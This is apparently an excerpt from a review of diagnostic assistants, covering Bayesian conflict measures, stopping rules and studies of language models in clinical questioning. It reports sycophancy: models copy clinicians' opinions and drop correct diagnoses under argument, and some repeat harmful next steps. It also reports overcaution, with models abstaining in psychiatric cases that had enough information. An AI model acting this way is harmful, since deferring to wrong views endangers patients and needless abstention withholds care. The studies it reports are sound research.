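When clinicians enter findings by hand, the difficulty is that they may do so selectively. A doctor who suspects a clot may enter the swollen leg but leave out the normal pulse and oxygen level that she also checked. An ordinary program treats the omitted findings as unknown, so it overestimates the probability of an embolism. She can avoid this by entering the normal results too.

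### Fixing the diagnosis

Some programs let a clinician set a diagnosis to "true" in the same way as a finding. If the clinician does this with embolism, its probability becomes 100% and the probabilities of the other diagnoses become zero. Later findings cannot change this, because Bayes' rule updates a probability by multiplying it, and zero multiplied by any number is still zero. Every further question about the diagnosis therefore has an expected information gain of zero, so an assistant that chooses questions by this score will not prioritize those that might show the clinician to be wrong.

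Fixing a diagnosis is still useful as a temporary experiment. Setting embolism to "true" raises the predicted probability of a swollen leg from 5.6% to 40%, so the doctor knows what to look for. She should remove the entry before continuing. If she has a strong suspicion, she can enter it as uncertain evidence for the diagnosis. A likelihood ratio of 10 to 1 in favor of embolism raises its probability from 1.8% to 15.5%, and later findings can still lower it. The suspicion has to rest on information the program doesn't already have, or the program will count the same evidence twice.

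### Warnings about conflicting findings

A program that accepts every entry as certain can still check whether the entries fit together. Jensen, Chamberlain and colleagues (1990), in *Analysis in HUGIN of Data Conflict*, propose a simple measure:

Conflict = log₂ [ P(x) × P(y) × P(z) ÷ P(x, y, z) ]

The top of the fraction is how often the findings would occur together if they were unrelated, and the bottom is how often they occur together according to the model. Findings with a common cause should occur together more often than unrelated ones, so the measure should be negative, and a positive value may indicate a problem.

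Before any questions are answered, the chest-pain model gives "no fever" a probability of 0.715, a tender chest 0.520 and a swollen leg 0.085. The product of these probabilities is 0.0316, while the model's probability for all three findings together is 0.0265. The conflict measure is therefore log₂(0.0316 ÷ 0.0265), or about 0.25, which is a weak sign of conflict. Without the swollen leg, the measure is −0.34.

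Jensen and colleagues found a real error this way. They tested the measure on part of MUNIN, a program for diagnosing nerve and muscle disorders, and asked Steen Andreassen, who had built the model, for a complete set of normal findings for one muscle. The conflict was 23.3. Breaking it down by groups of findings pointed to a small part of the network. Andreassen then realised he had given them 200 microvolts for one amplitude instead of 540. With the right value, the conflict fell to −1.5.

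A warning can appear even when nobody has made a mistake. The patient may have a rare condition that produces an unusual combination of findings, or the model may not cover the case. Jensen and colleagues give the example of a program that monitors pregnancy through blood tests and is given a man's blood. The program can't distinguish such a case from bad data. In the chest-pain example, the tender chest points to a strained muscle and the swollen leg to a clot. A patient could have both, but the model allows only one diagnosis at a time.

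To check for a rare case, the program can look for a diagnosis that explains the conflict away. A diagnosis does this if the findings raise its probability by enough:

log₂ [ P(diagnosis | findings) ÷ P(diagnosis) ] > conflict

The left side is log₂(12.8 ÷ 10), or 0.36, for embolism and log₂(86.0 ÷ 60), or 0.52, for muscle or rib pain. Both are above 0.25, so either diagnosis would account for the findings, and the doctor can't tell from the test which is right or whether the leg is really swollen.

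The measure also misses errors that fit the expected pattern. If the leg is swollen but the doctor records it as normal by mistake, the conflict is −0.38 and no warning appears, although this is the more dangerous error. The measure is more useful for checking a diagnosis that a doctor has set by hand. If she sets embolism to "true" with only "no fever" and "chest tender" on record, the conflict jumps from −0.34 to 2.1. Jensen and colleagues saw the same thing when they entered a muscle disease together with a healthy person's findings. But they tried only a few cases and say more work is needed to interpret particular positive values.

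### When the assistant is a language model

In a Bayesian network, a finding and an opinion about the diagnosis are separate entries, but a language model receives both as text. A doctor who types "left leg swollen, I think it's a clot" has entered a finding and suggested a diagnosis in the same line. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, measured how much the opinion affects the model's recommendations.

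The study used 61 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, with the published discussion removed to leave only the facts of the case. Eight models in 21 configurations gave a differential and recommended next steps, 20 times per case in each of three conditions. In the first, the model had only the case. In the second, it also had an expert's list of diagnoses, which included the correct one, and a list of sensible next steps. In the third, the clinician's list omitted the correct diagnosis, and the next steps were errors that an inexperienced doctor might plausibly make. The model was always instructed to do its own analysis and not to copy the clinician.

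The models still copied a lot. The share of answers with at least three of the expert's diagnoses rose from 65.8% to 93.5%, and the share with at least three of the expert's next steps from 20.3% to 53.8%. The researchers also gave GPT-4o the notes that 28 real clinicians had written on six other cases, and the share of answers with at least three of the clinician's diagnoses rose from 8.3% to 79.4%.

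When given the expert's view, the models included the correct diagnosis 20.4 percentage points more often on average, and all 21 configurations improved. When given the misleading view, they included it 5.4 points less often, and the drop was statistically significant in 14 configurations. GPT-4o's rate fell the most, by 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro's barely fell. GPT-5's rate fell by 10.4 points without its reasoning mode, but by only 1.7 to 4.4 points at higher reasoning settings.

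These averages do not mean that good advice helps four times as much as bad advice hurts. The expert's list contained the answer, so a model could improve just by copying it, and Lopez and colleagues can't separate copying from better reasoning. The misleading list only left the answer out. The researchers also tested a stronger form of pressure, in which a doctor argues for a wrong diagnosis. After each model chose a final diagnosis, they gave it a clinician's argument with five supporting reasons, which favored the correct diagnosis if the model was wrong and a plausible wrong one if it was right.

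| Model | Switched from wrong to correct | Switched from correct to wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100.0% | 97.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100.0% | 99.6% |
| GPT-5 without reasoning | 86.4% | 45.7% |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 26.3–27.5% | 5.6–7.3% |
| Qwen3 80B with reasoning | 11.9% | 6.6% |

GPT-4o and Llama changed their diagnosis in response to almost any argument, so their agreement is little evidence that the doctor is right. GPT-5 with reasoning rarely abandoned a correct diagnosis, but it also rejected nearly three quarters of valid corrections, so a doctor who argues with it will usually fail to change its diagnosis even when she is right. Giving reasons had no consistent effect across models. GPT-5 without reasoning switched to the wrong diagnosis more often when the clinician gave reasons (45.7%, compared with 16.5% for a bare assertion), but Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so less often (42.9%,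 compared with 73.9%).

The models also repeated harmful advice. Clinicians rated 246 of the misleading next steps as harmful, and the published percentages imply that 27 of these were in the most serious category, errors that could cause or hasten death. On average, the models repeated 32.1% of these 27 at least once in 20 attempts. That figure overstates the risk from a single answer, and some of the steps would have appeared without the clinician's input. When the researchers kept only recommendations that appeared in more than half of the attempts, the figure fell to 5.3%, but this filter also removed 20.5% of the expert's helpful steps.

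A simpler remedy was to state that the clinician was not confident in the reasoning. With GPT-5, this recovered the accuracy lost to the misleading view and kept the benefit of the expert's view. A low likelihood ratio in a Bayesian network can't do both, because it weakens a true report as much as a false one. But none of the wording changes reliably stopped GPT-5 from repeating the most dangerous steps.

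Lopez and colleagues also recommend that clinicians get the model's independent analysis before they enter their own view, especially with models that agree easily. This stops the model from copying the clinician's opinion in its first list of diagnoses, but not in anything it writes afterwards, and the researchers warn that the risk returns as soon as somebody combines the two views. The assistant should therefore keep the first list unchanged and show any revised list next to it, so that the doctor can see which diagnoses appeared only after she gave her opinion.

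The researchers did not test this procedure with doctors or measure how the models' answers affected clinicians' decisions. Their cases contained all the findings from the start, so the study doesn't show how a model handles a finding added later. In the chest-pain case, the doctor could enter the swollen leg straight away, since the independent analysis needs it, but keep her suspicion of a clot to herself until the assistant has given its list.

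## Stopping the questions early

In the chest-pain example, an assistant with a 95% threshold stops before anyone has looked at the patient's legs. Whether it should stop then depends on what the next answer could change, which most stopping rules don't take into account.

### The usual stopping rules

Four rules are common, and assistants often combine them. The settings in the table are examples.

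| Rule | Example setting | Chest-pain interview after two answers |
|---|---|---|
| Probability threshold | The leading diagnosis reaches 95% | Muscle or rib pain is at 96.9% |
| Too little expected gain | No remaining question is worth 0.05 bits | The leg question is worth 0.014 bits |
| Cap on questions | Two questions | The assistant has asked two |
| Unchanged differential | A new answer leaves the ranking as it was | The second answer did not change the order |

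All four rules end the interview before the leg question. Their agreement means little, because three of them depend on muscle pain being far ahead. The threshold does not depend on what makes up the other 3.1%, so a possible clot counts the same as a second harmless complaint. The leg question was worth 0.06 bits at the start and is worth even less now, because embolism has become less likely. An unchanged ranking may only mean that the latest questions did not test the alternatives. A cap is unrelated to the diagnosis, but it prevents an endless interview if the other rules never apply.

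*A knowledge-guided agentic framework for mitigating patient-context ambiguity in health queries* (Abbasian, Farahani and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that combines several of these rules. It sits between a patient and a chatbot and asks follow-up questions before the chatbot answers. The program takes the possible diagnoses from a knowledge graph, a database of links between symptoms and diagnoses. It asks the question with the highest expected information gain and removes every diagnosis that conflicts with the answer. It stops when the answers support one diagnosis or a group of closely related ones, when no useful question remains, or when it reaches its limit on questions. If the evidence is still insufficient, it abstains.

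In this program, a 95% probability threshold for stopping could be met only when a single diagnosis was left. All diagnoses start with equal weight, and an answer either removes a diagnosis or leaves it in, so two remaining diagnoses have 50% each. Abbasian and colleagues warn that the weights are not clinical probabilities. A common cold and a rare cancer would have the same weight, and one wrong answer could permanently remove the right diagnosis.

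The researchers tested the program on 1,034 synthetic patients with about half of their symptoms hidden. A simulated patient answered each question from the full record. The program abstained on 35 cases (3.4%). In the cases it answered, the chatbot's first choice did not match the exact diagnosis 26% to 40% of the time, depending on the language model. Abstaining therefore prevented few of the errors. Many errors were near misses, however, and the right diagnosis was among the first five about 94% of the time. The test could not show what happens when real patients misunderstand questions or don't know the answer.

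### Deciding by what the doctor would do

Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer proposed a different basis for stopping in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). They start from the decision instead of the diagnosis. A doctor who suspects a disease can do nothing about it, test for it, or treat it without a test. Two probabilities separate these choices:

Testing threshold = (F × R + T) ÷ (F × R + S × B)

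Test-treatment threshold = ((1 − F) × R − T) ÷ ((1 − F) × R + (1 − S) × B)

B is the benefit of treating someone who has the disease, R is the harm of treating someone who doesn't, and T is the harm of the test itself. S is the chance of a positive test in a patient with the disease, and F is the chance in a patient without it. Below the first threshold, the disease is too unlikely to justify a test. Above the second, the doctor should treat without testing, because the disease is so likely that the harm of the test and of the cases it would miss outweighs the unnecessary treatment it would prevent.

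Suppose B is 500 units, R is 100 and T is 19, and the scan is positive in 95% of patients with an embolism and 5% of patients without one. The testing threshold is then 24 ÷ 480 = 5%, the figure the hospital in the previous section used. The test-treatment threshold is 76 ÷ 120 = 63%. At a 1.8% probability of embolism, the doctor should neither scan nor treat.

Emergency doctors use a stopping rule based on this approach, the PERC rule for pulmonary embolism. Jeffrey Kline and colleagues published it in 2004, after using Pauker and Kassirer's method to calculate a testing threshold of 1.8%. The rule lists eight findings, and if a low-risk patient has none of them, the doctor can stop looking for an embolism without any test. One of the eight is swelling in one leg, so a doctor who follows the rule can't stop before checking the legs, however likely a strained muscle seems.

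### The same-decision probability

The two thresholds tell the doctor what to do at the current probability, but not whether another answer would change it. Adnan Darwiche and Arthur Choi introduced a measure of this in *Same-Decision Probability* (2010). Chen, Choi and Darwiche (2014), in *Algorithms and Applications for the Same-Decision Probability*, proposed using it to decide when to stop. It is the chance that the doctor would make the same decision if she knew the answers to the remaining questions:

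Same-decision probability = sum of P(answers | findings so far), over all the answers that leave the decision unchanged

Only the leg question remains in the example.

| Answer | Chance | Embolism afterwards | Decision with a 5% testing threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| One leg is swollen | 5.6% | 12.8% | Test |
| Neither leg is swollen | 94.4% | 1.1% | Don't test |

The current decision is not to test, so the same-decision probability is 94.4%.

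Stopping after these two answers is risky because a missed embolism can kill. Of 1,000 patients who give these answers, 18 have an embolism. If the doctor checked everyone's legs, she would find swelling in 56 patients and send them for a scan. Seven of those 56 have an embolism, and they go home without a scan if she stops before checking. The other 11 patients with an embolism have normal legs and go home in either case.

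The same-decision probability measures how often the decision would change, but not how much harm the wrong decision does, which the harm figures above show. Looking at the legs of all 1,000 patients and scanning the 56 with swelling prevents about 2,100 units of harm, or 2.1 per patient, after subtracting the harm of the scans and of unnecessary treatment. Looking at the legs does the patient almost no harm, so the doctor should look. If the same information required a procedure that did 3 units of harm to each patient, she should stop. The same-decision probability would be 94.4% in both cases, so no fixed cut-off for it can be right in both.

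The same-decision probability also depends on the testing threshold. If the hospital tests everyone above 1.5%, this patient already qualifies, but a finding of normal legs would lower the probability to 1.1%, and the hospital would cancel the test. With that threshold, the same-decision probability would be 5.6%. The measure also covers only the questions in the model. The chest-pain table has no row for recent surgery or an earlier clot, and either could change the decision. Adding such questions makes the calculation longer because it has to cover every combination of answers, and ten yes-or-no questions have 1,024 combinations.

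### ACTMED's rule and the tests it saves

ACTMED, the program that recommends tests, also stops when the next test is unlikely to bring the probability near a decision threshold, which Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues set at 50%. A setting called γ (gamma) determines how far towards 50% a test must be expected to move the probability. At a γ of 0.5, the program orders another test only if some test has an expected shift at least as large as a move halfway from the current probability to 50%.

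For an embolism with a probability of 1.8%, the target is 25.9%, which requires a shift of 0.69 bits. The leg question has an expected shift of 0.014 bits, so ACTMED would stop. If the decision threshold were 5% instead of 50%, the target would be 3.4% and the required shift only 0.008 bits, so ACTMED would ask about the legs. A 50% threshold is suitable for deciding whether a disease is more likely than not, but not for a disease that doctors test for at 5%.

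The table gives the average number of tests that ACTMED ordered with GPT-4o, out of a maximum of three.

| γ | Hepatitis C | Diabetes | Kidney disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.67 | 2.27 | 1.35 |
| 0.5 | 2.41 | 1.90 | 1.09 |
| 0.7 | 2.27 | 1.69 | 1.04 |

(The published formula implies that a higher γ leads to more tests, while the results show fewer. The two agree at 0.5, the value in the chest-pain calculation.)

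Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues report that early stopping reduced testing by nearly 50%, with accuracy similar to or better than that of methods that always used three tests. The reduction is measured against a cap of three tests, which the researchers chose. Across the three diseases and both GPT-4o and its smaller version, it averaged 46% at the highest γ and 29% at the lowest. At the highest γ, GPT-4o used 65% fewer tests for kidney disease and 24% fewer for hepatitis. Both models had near-perfect accuracy on kidney disease even with few tests, so the rule reduced testing most where the diagnosis was easiest. The datasets contain about 1,000 patients in total, and each case asks whether one disease is present, so the results can't show whether the rule is safe when a harmless diagnosis is in the lead and a dangerous one is still possible.

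### Setting a limit on errors

In *Safe to Stop?*, Wu and Rus (2026) check a stopping rule by its error rate over many patients. Their program, CROS, works on top of a diagnostic model that proposes a diagnosis and a next test at each stage. A second model estimates the risk that the current diagnosis is wrong. CROS continues with the proposed tests until the estimated risk is low enough to accept the diagnosis, and defers the case to a clinician if that does not happen within a set number of tests.

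The user sets in advance the maximum share of accepted diagnoses that can be wrong (25% in the study) and the minimum share of patients for whom CROS must accept a diagnosis (70%). Without the minimum, a program could avoid errors by deferring nearly everyone. The researchers then fix the complete rule and run it on a separate group of patients to calibrate it.

CROS accepted diagnoses for 280 of the 367 patients in this group, and 51 of those diagnoses were wrong. A true error rate of 25% would produce 70 errors on average, and 51 or fewer only 0.43% of the time. A true acceptance rate of 70% would produce 257 acceptances on average, and 280 or more only 0.44% of the time. The rule passes because the larger of these two probabilities is below 5%. A rule that breaks either limit has at most a 5% chance of passing this test. The guarantee holds even if the risk estimates are poor, because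 the test counts actual errors.

The patients came from an American hospital database and had gone to the emergency department with abdominal pain. The diagnostic model, a version of the small open model Qwen2.5 7B, chose among nine diagnoses. The results below are for a further 367 patients.

| Stopping rule | Wrong among accepted diagnoses | Patients given a diagnosis | Tests per patient |
|---|---|---|---|
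| Stop after the history | 28.3% | 100% | 0 |
| Do all 12 tests | 34.3% | 100% | 12 |
| Model's own stopping rule | 30.8% | 100% | 1.53 |
| Model's own rule, deferring when unsure | 23.2% | 77.4% | 1.53 |
| Confidence threshold | 25.7% | 79.6% | 3.64 |
| CROS | 16.9% | 78.8% | 0.68 |

CROS passes about a fifth of patients to a clinician, so the fairest comparison is with the two other rules that defer. It made clearly fewer errors than either, with fewer tests. Its advantage comes from the second model. When one wrong and one correct diagnosis were picked at random, that model gave the wrong one a higher risk score 85% of the time. The diagnostic model's own stopping score did so 55% of the time, barely better than chance.

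The diagnostic model did worse with all 12 tests than with the history alone. The researchers took the results from old hospital records, and about two thirds of the tests the model selected had no recorded result, so this doesn't show that tests are harmful. But continuing is not automatically the safe choice with a weak model and incomplete data.

Wu and Rus do not claim that CROS is safe. They explain that its guarantee requires calibration patients whose diagnoses nobody has used in designing the rule, and that they had already seen these diagnoses during earlier work. The figures above are therefore exploratory. The design was also unstable. When the researchers rebuilt the rule 20 times, dividing the development patients differently each time, this version of CROS passed only 6 times, while a simpler version passed 15 times.

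The guarantee also holds only on average across patients. CROS was wrong in 3 of 85 accepted cases of appendicitis, 9 of 27 of pancreatitis, 9 of 18 of diverticulitis (an inflammation of the bowel wall) and all 10 of nonspecific abdominal pain. These groups are small, but a hospital that sees more patients with the last three conditions could exceed the 25% limit even with a rule that passed. The limit also counts every error equally, so missing a clot would count the same as missing a strain.

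### When psychiatrists would have stopped

Presacan, Grama and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Before You Diagnose*, compared the stopping points of language models with those of psychiatrists. Their benchmark, Safe-Psych, contains 1,048 anonymised notes from a psychiatric hospital in Romania. Each note has up to five sections, starting with the presenting symptoms and ending with other relevant diagnoses, such as a stroke or epilepsy. Two psychiatrists read every note and marked the earliest section at which there was enough information for a diagnosis, or judged the whole note insufficient. A third settled disagreements over the diagnosis or whether a note was sufficient. The models received one section at a time and could ask for more information, abstain, or give a diagnosis, which ended the case.

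When the models were simply asked for a diagnosis, they made most of their diagnoses before the psychiatrists' stopping point. These early diagnoses were less accurate than those made at the right time. In cases where the psychiatrists wanted more than the first section, Claude Opus 4.6 asked for more over half the time, GPT-5.4 about a quarter of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash less than a tenth of the time. The models probably stopped early partly because they were told to provide a diagnosis at every step.

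The models made fewer early diagnoses when instructions allowed them to ask questions or abstain, but they then left many patients undiagnosed. The same trade-off appeared when the models received the complete note and could abstain.

| Model | Diagnosed when information was insufficient | Abstained when information was sufficient |
|---|---|---|
| Med42 8B, a medical model | 91.6% | 4.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.1% | 14.5% |
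| Qwen3 32B | 69.0% | 20.7% |
| Mistral 3.1 24B | 24.0% | 58.3% |

A supervisor can't correct this with a general instruction to be careful, because the more cautious model was cautious with the wrong patients too. Giving Gemini 2.5 Flash a larger reasoning budget didn't solve the problem either, as it still abstained in about 71% of the cases with sufficient information.

The table's first column is less certain than the second, because the psychiatrists judged only about 9% of the notes insufficient. They also marked the stopping points after reading the full note, and Presacan and colleagues point out that hindsight may have made the early sections look more informative than they were. A psychiatrist with a real patient might have waited longer, in which case the models stopped even earlier than the results suggest.

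### When the clinician ends the questions

A clinician may have good reasons to stop before the assistant does. In an emergency, every further test delays treatment. The harm of this delay can be added to T in Pauker and Kassirer's formulas. If T rises from 19 to 60 units and nothing else changes, the testing threshold rises from 5% to 14% and the test-treatment threshold falls from 63% to 29%. A doctor who puts the probability of an embolism at 40% should therefore scan a stable patient but treat an unstable one immediately.

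Each question is a greater burden on a patient who is in severe pain or frightened, and the answers may be less reliable. The clinician can postpone questions that wouldn't affect immediate care and record them as unasked. If she enters "no" instead, the assistant will treat it as evidence.

She may also know enough to act without knowing the diagnosis. If two diagnoses are equally likely and both require an ambulance, she can call one before asking more questions. The same-decision probability for calling the ambulance is 100%, although neither diagnosis is near a 95% threshold. By contrast, in the chest-pain case the diagnosis looks nearly certain, but the decision about testing is still open.

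The danger of stopping the questions early is premature closure, which means settling on a diagnosis before properly examining the alternatives. *Diagnostic Error in Internal Medicine* (Graber, Franklin and Gordon, 2005) analysed 100 diagnostic errors, 33 of which involved a death. Errors in the doctors' thinking or knowledge contributed to 74% of the cases, and premature closure was the most common single cause.

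This is strong evidence that premature closure matters, but it doesn't show how often doctors stop too early. The researchers selected cases that had gone wrong, so they could not count the doctors who stopped just as early and were right. They also knew each outcome, which makes an unasked question look more important than it may have looked at the time.

An assistant can make premature closure more or less likely. A doctor who already suspects a strained muscle may see 96.9% on the screen and take it as independent support. If she told a language model what she suspected, its agreement may partly reflect her own opinion, as Lopez and colleagues found. A more useful screen would list the unasked questions that could still change the decision. For this patient, it would show a 5.6% chance that one leg is swollen, a finding that would raise the probability of embolism above the testing threshold.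 The doctor could still stop, knowing which questions she had left out.

Whether this would help is unknown. The experiments on ACTMED, CROS and Safe-Psych all measured where programs stop, and in none of them did a clinician cut the questions short. (Halting a live interview for the patient's safety is a different kind of intervention.)

### Giving a diagnosis, staying undecided or handing over

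Once the questions end, the assistant can name a diagnosis, report that it is undecided, or hand the patient to a clinician. Naming a diagnosis is the quickest option and the hardest to reverse. If the chest-pain assistant reports "muscle or rib pain", the patient has little reason to mention a swollen calf later.

Stopping without choosing between the remaining diagnoses keeps them all in view, and it is often sufficient. Viral sinusitis and a viral sore throat usually need much the same care, so an assistant that can't tell them apart can still give useful advice. This doesn't work if the remaining diagnoses need different treatment. A patient who hears only that there isn't enough information may go home with no plan. Abstentions in a benchmark don't show this risk, because no patient has to decide what to do next.

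Deferring to a clinician makes her responsible for the next step, but it uses her time. Wu and Rus set the cost of each deferral at 10 units, compared with 12 for a CT scan. When a deferral cost more than about 22 units, the diagnostic model's own stopping rule cost less than CROS, but it gave a wrong diagnosis to 30.8% of all patients, compared with 13.3% for CROS. These figures leave out what happens to the deferred patients, whose cases CROS rated as riskiest. The study did not measure how many of them a clinician would diagnose correctly.

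A handover also depends on what information the clinician receives. If she received only "unable to diagnose", she would have to start again. If she received "muscle or rib pain, 96.9%", she might conclude that nothing is left to do. With "embolism 1.8%, legs not examined", she would know to start by examining the legs, because embolism is still possible.

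## What goes wrong when the questioning runs to its end unchallenged

Suppose the chest-pain patient has a swollen leg but calls it "no worse than usual", and the assistant records no swelling. The probability of embolism is then 1.1% instead of 12.8%. A swollen leg is 8 times as likely with an embolism as with muscle pain (0.40 ÷ 0.05), while a normal leg is only 0.63 times as likely (0.60 ÷ 0.95). Later answers would therefore have to favor embolism over muscle pain by about 13 to 1 (8 ÷ 0.63) to make up for the mistake. The assistant is also less likely to ask the questions that could produce such answers, because at 1.1% an embolism adds little to any question's expected information gain.

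If the right diagnosis isn't on the list, no answer can lead to it. The chest-pain table has no column for a heart attack, so a patient who is having one still gets probabilities that add up to 100% across the three listed conditions.

The table also assumes a single disease. If the patient has both a strained muscle and an embolism, the strain makes the chest tender, and the assistant counts the tenderness as evidence against embolism. The probability of embolism falls from 11.9% to 1.8%, although every answer is correct.

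### A wrong flowchart, followed correctly

A rule tree can go wrong before its first question if the wrong tree is chosen. TriageMD, the chatbot that follows American Medical Association flowcharts, picked the wrong chart for about 15% of simulated opening statements but misread fewer than 1% of replies. Reading every reply correctly doesn't help a patient on the wrong chart, because the replies answer the wrong questions. These figures come from a 2025 preprint by Liu and colleagues, whose study appeared in *Nature Health* in 2026. They tested the two steps separately and did not follow simulated patients from the first complaint to the final recommendation. If errors are independent, a chart would need about 18 questions before misread replies led as many patients astray as the choice of chart does.

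Many of the wrong picks came from opening statements that mentioned related symptoms together, such as chest pain and shortness of breath. An embolism often causes both, so a patient with one could easily end up on either chart. Some charts contain a box that sends the patient to another chart, which may correct a wrong start by luck.

Real patients will probably be harder to match to the correct chart than the simulated ones. Language models wrote the simulated patients' opening statements from the name and description of the correct chart, and TriageMD then searched those same descriptions. Even so, its accuracy ranged from 79.6% to 90.6% depending on which model wrote the statements. Liu and colleagues suspect that the harder statements were vaguer.

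They suggest showing patients the three closest charts as well as the recommended one. The correct chart was among those three 95.3% of the time, so somebody who always recognised it would cut the share of wrong charts from about 15% to 5%. A patient who doesn't know whether the pain or the breathlessness matters more can't be relied on to recognise the right chart, but a clinician could in a few seconds.

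TriageMD continued with a wrong interpretation after 1.9% of brief replies but only 0.3% of vague ones, because it usually detected the vagueness and asked the patient to confirm. The error rate for brief replies was higher partly because one of the models that played patients often wrote an indirect "yes".

### Why a long interview can look thorough

Suppose that after finding the chest tender, the assistant asks whether it hurts to twist or to raise an arm, as two separate questions. Suppose also that each symptom, like tenderness, occurs in 80% of patients with muscle pain and 10% of patients with either of the other two diagnoses. The patient says yes to both, and the probability of embolism falls from 1.8% to 0.03%. If the doctor then finds a swollen leg, the probability of embolism rises to only 0.2%, compared with 12.8% without the two extra questions.

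The extra answers are mostly the same evidence counted again, because a chest that hurts when pressed usually hurts on movement too. A doctor reading the transcript would see a careful history of the pain and might not notice that the questions tested only one explanation.

*Strong Reasoning Isn't Enough* measures how much of the available evidence language models collect. The researchers split 1,000 cases from five sources into single facts, such as a symptom or a test result. A simulated patient revealed at most two facts per answer, and a separate program returned test results on request. Ten models each had up to 16 turns per case. The researchers compared each model's diagnoses with those it made from the complete record. The table gives the results for GPT-5, the strongest model in the study.

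| Source of cases | Correct with the full record | Correct after an interview | Share of facts collected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam-style cases | 97.5% | 78.0% | 31.3% |
| Skin conditions | 93.5% | 75.0% | 54.9% |
| Hospital records | 64.0% | 47.0% | 35.2% |
| Difficult published cases | 75.0% | 47.0% | 55.4% |
| Rare diseases | 75.0% | 37.0% | 42.7% |

Accuracy fell by an average of about 20 percentage points across all ten models when they had to ask for the evidence. The share of facts collected is a crude measure, because it counts a decisive symptom and a trivial one equally. On the exam-style cases, GPT-5 missed more than two thirds of the facts and was still right 78% of the time.

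Dividing the work between two models gives better evidence that the questioning was at fault. GPT-5-mini diagnosed 51.5% of cases correctly when it collected the evidence itself, and 58.2% when Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, collected it. Qwen was right in only 26.6% of cases when it did both jobs, so a model that is poor at diagnosis can still be better at collecting evidence. Medical training did not guarantee good questions. On the exam-style cases, the accuracy of Meditron3-8B, a version of Llama 3.1 8B with extra training on clinical data, fell from 68.0% to 20.5% when it had to ask questions, while the original Llama's fell only from 67.0% to 57.5%.

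The researchers also tried an automated challenge. Before the program could give a diagnosis, a language model checked whether the evidence supported it and, if not, sent back a list of what was missing. This raised GPT-5-mini's accuracy on rare diseases from 15.5% to 32.0%. However, a simpler method reached 30.5% by finishing the interview and then diagnosing from a written summary, so most of the improvement may have come from separating the questions from the diagnosis. Both results are far below the 68.0% that GPT-5-mini reached with the full record.

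### Two diseases at once

Newer models still have trouble interviewing patients, especially those with more than one condition. *CLIMB* (Kesmen, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on artificial patients with one to four conditions. It used 800 cases built from DDXPlus, a collection of synthetic patient records, and 800 from ePOCT+, a set of decision rules for treating children. Each case combined the findings of its conditions and added one or two unrelated complaints. The models could ask up to 20 questions and were not told how many conditions to look for.

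No model named the exact set of conditions in more than 10% of interviews overall. The table shows how often two of the models did so on the DDXPlus cases.

| Number of conditions | GPT-5.6, full record | GPT-5.6, interview | Gemini 3.8 Flash, full record | Gemini 3.8 Flash, interview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 27% | 76% | 22% |
| 2 | 10% | 6% | 23% | 8% |
| 3 | 4% | 0% | 4% | 1% |
| 4 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

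This score is strict. An answer with even one wrong extra diagnosis counts as wrong, so the results are low even for patients with one condition, which the models often found but listed alongside others. The records contained enough information, since a simple statistical classifier recovered 79 to 99% of the sets from them. However, the classifier had presumably learned from cases built in the same way, an advantage the language models lacked.

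An ordinary accuracy score would hide the problem. If a benchmark gives credit for naming any one of the patient's conditions, the models score higher on patients with more conditions because there are more correct answers.

To study how GPT-5.6 misses the second condition, Kesmen and colleagues then created patients with two equally serious conditions and opened each interview with findings from one of them. GPT-5.6 identified that condition about twice as often as the other, despite instructions not to stop at one. When the opening included symptoms that both conditions cause, it identified the other condition in 51% of cases, up from 37%, and both conditions in only 32%, up from 27%.

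GPT-5.6 still missed conditions in patients who had more than one, even when the researchers made it continue to 20 questions. They checked its list of diagnoses after each question. By the end, the list contained on average 1.3 correct diagnoses for patients with two conditions and 1.9 for patients with four. Most of the diagnoses added during the extra questions were wrong. A clinician who suspects a second disease should therefore ask about it directly, because the assistant is unlikely to find it by asking more questions.

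### Why doctors accept the result

A clinician who receives the finished diagnosis could still catch these errors, but automation bias makes this less likely. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite other information that should raise doubt. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each with a suggestion they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

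*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomized trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate the output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the six cases.

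| | Advice without planted errors | Errors planted in three of six cases |
|---|---|---|
| Score for diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% |
| Correct first diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% |

These averages appear to cover all six cases. If the errors did not affect the three cases with sound advice, the drop on the other three was about twice as large, or 29 percentage points for the first diagnosis. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the bad advice was probably larger still.

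The trial had no group without AI advice, so part of the difference could be because the second group missed the benefit of good advice on three cases, rather than because the errors did harm. Other evidence suggests that bad advice does harm. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, cites a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals in which incorrect AI recommendations lowered diagnostic accuracy below its starting level.

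In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians who saw a biased response from a model often failed to improve their answers or made them worse. Showing them the model's reasoning did not reduce this effect, although the estimates are very imprecise.

A warning tied to the particular case looks more promising. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi and colleagues, 2026) reports a second randomized trial, in which 72 physicians received advice from ChatGPT-5.1 with planted errors in three of six cases. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each case, based on how three other language models rated the advice. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The method depends on the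 other models detecting the error. They may detect planted errors easily, but they would give a green light to an error that all the models share.

### From final advice to a sequence of questions

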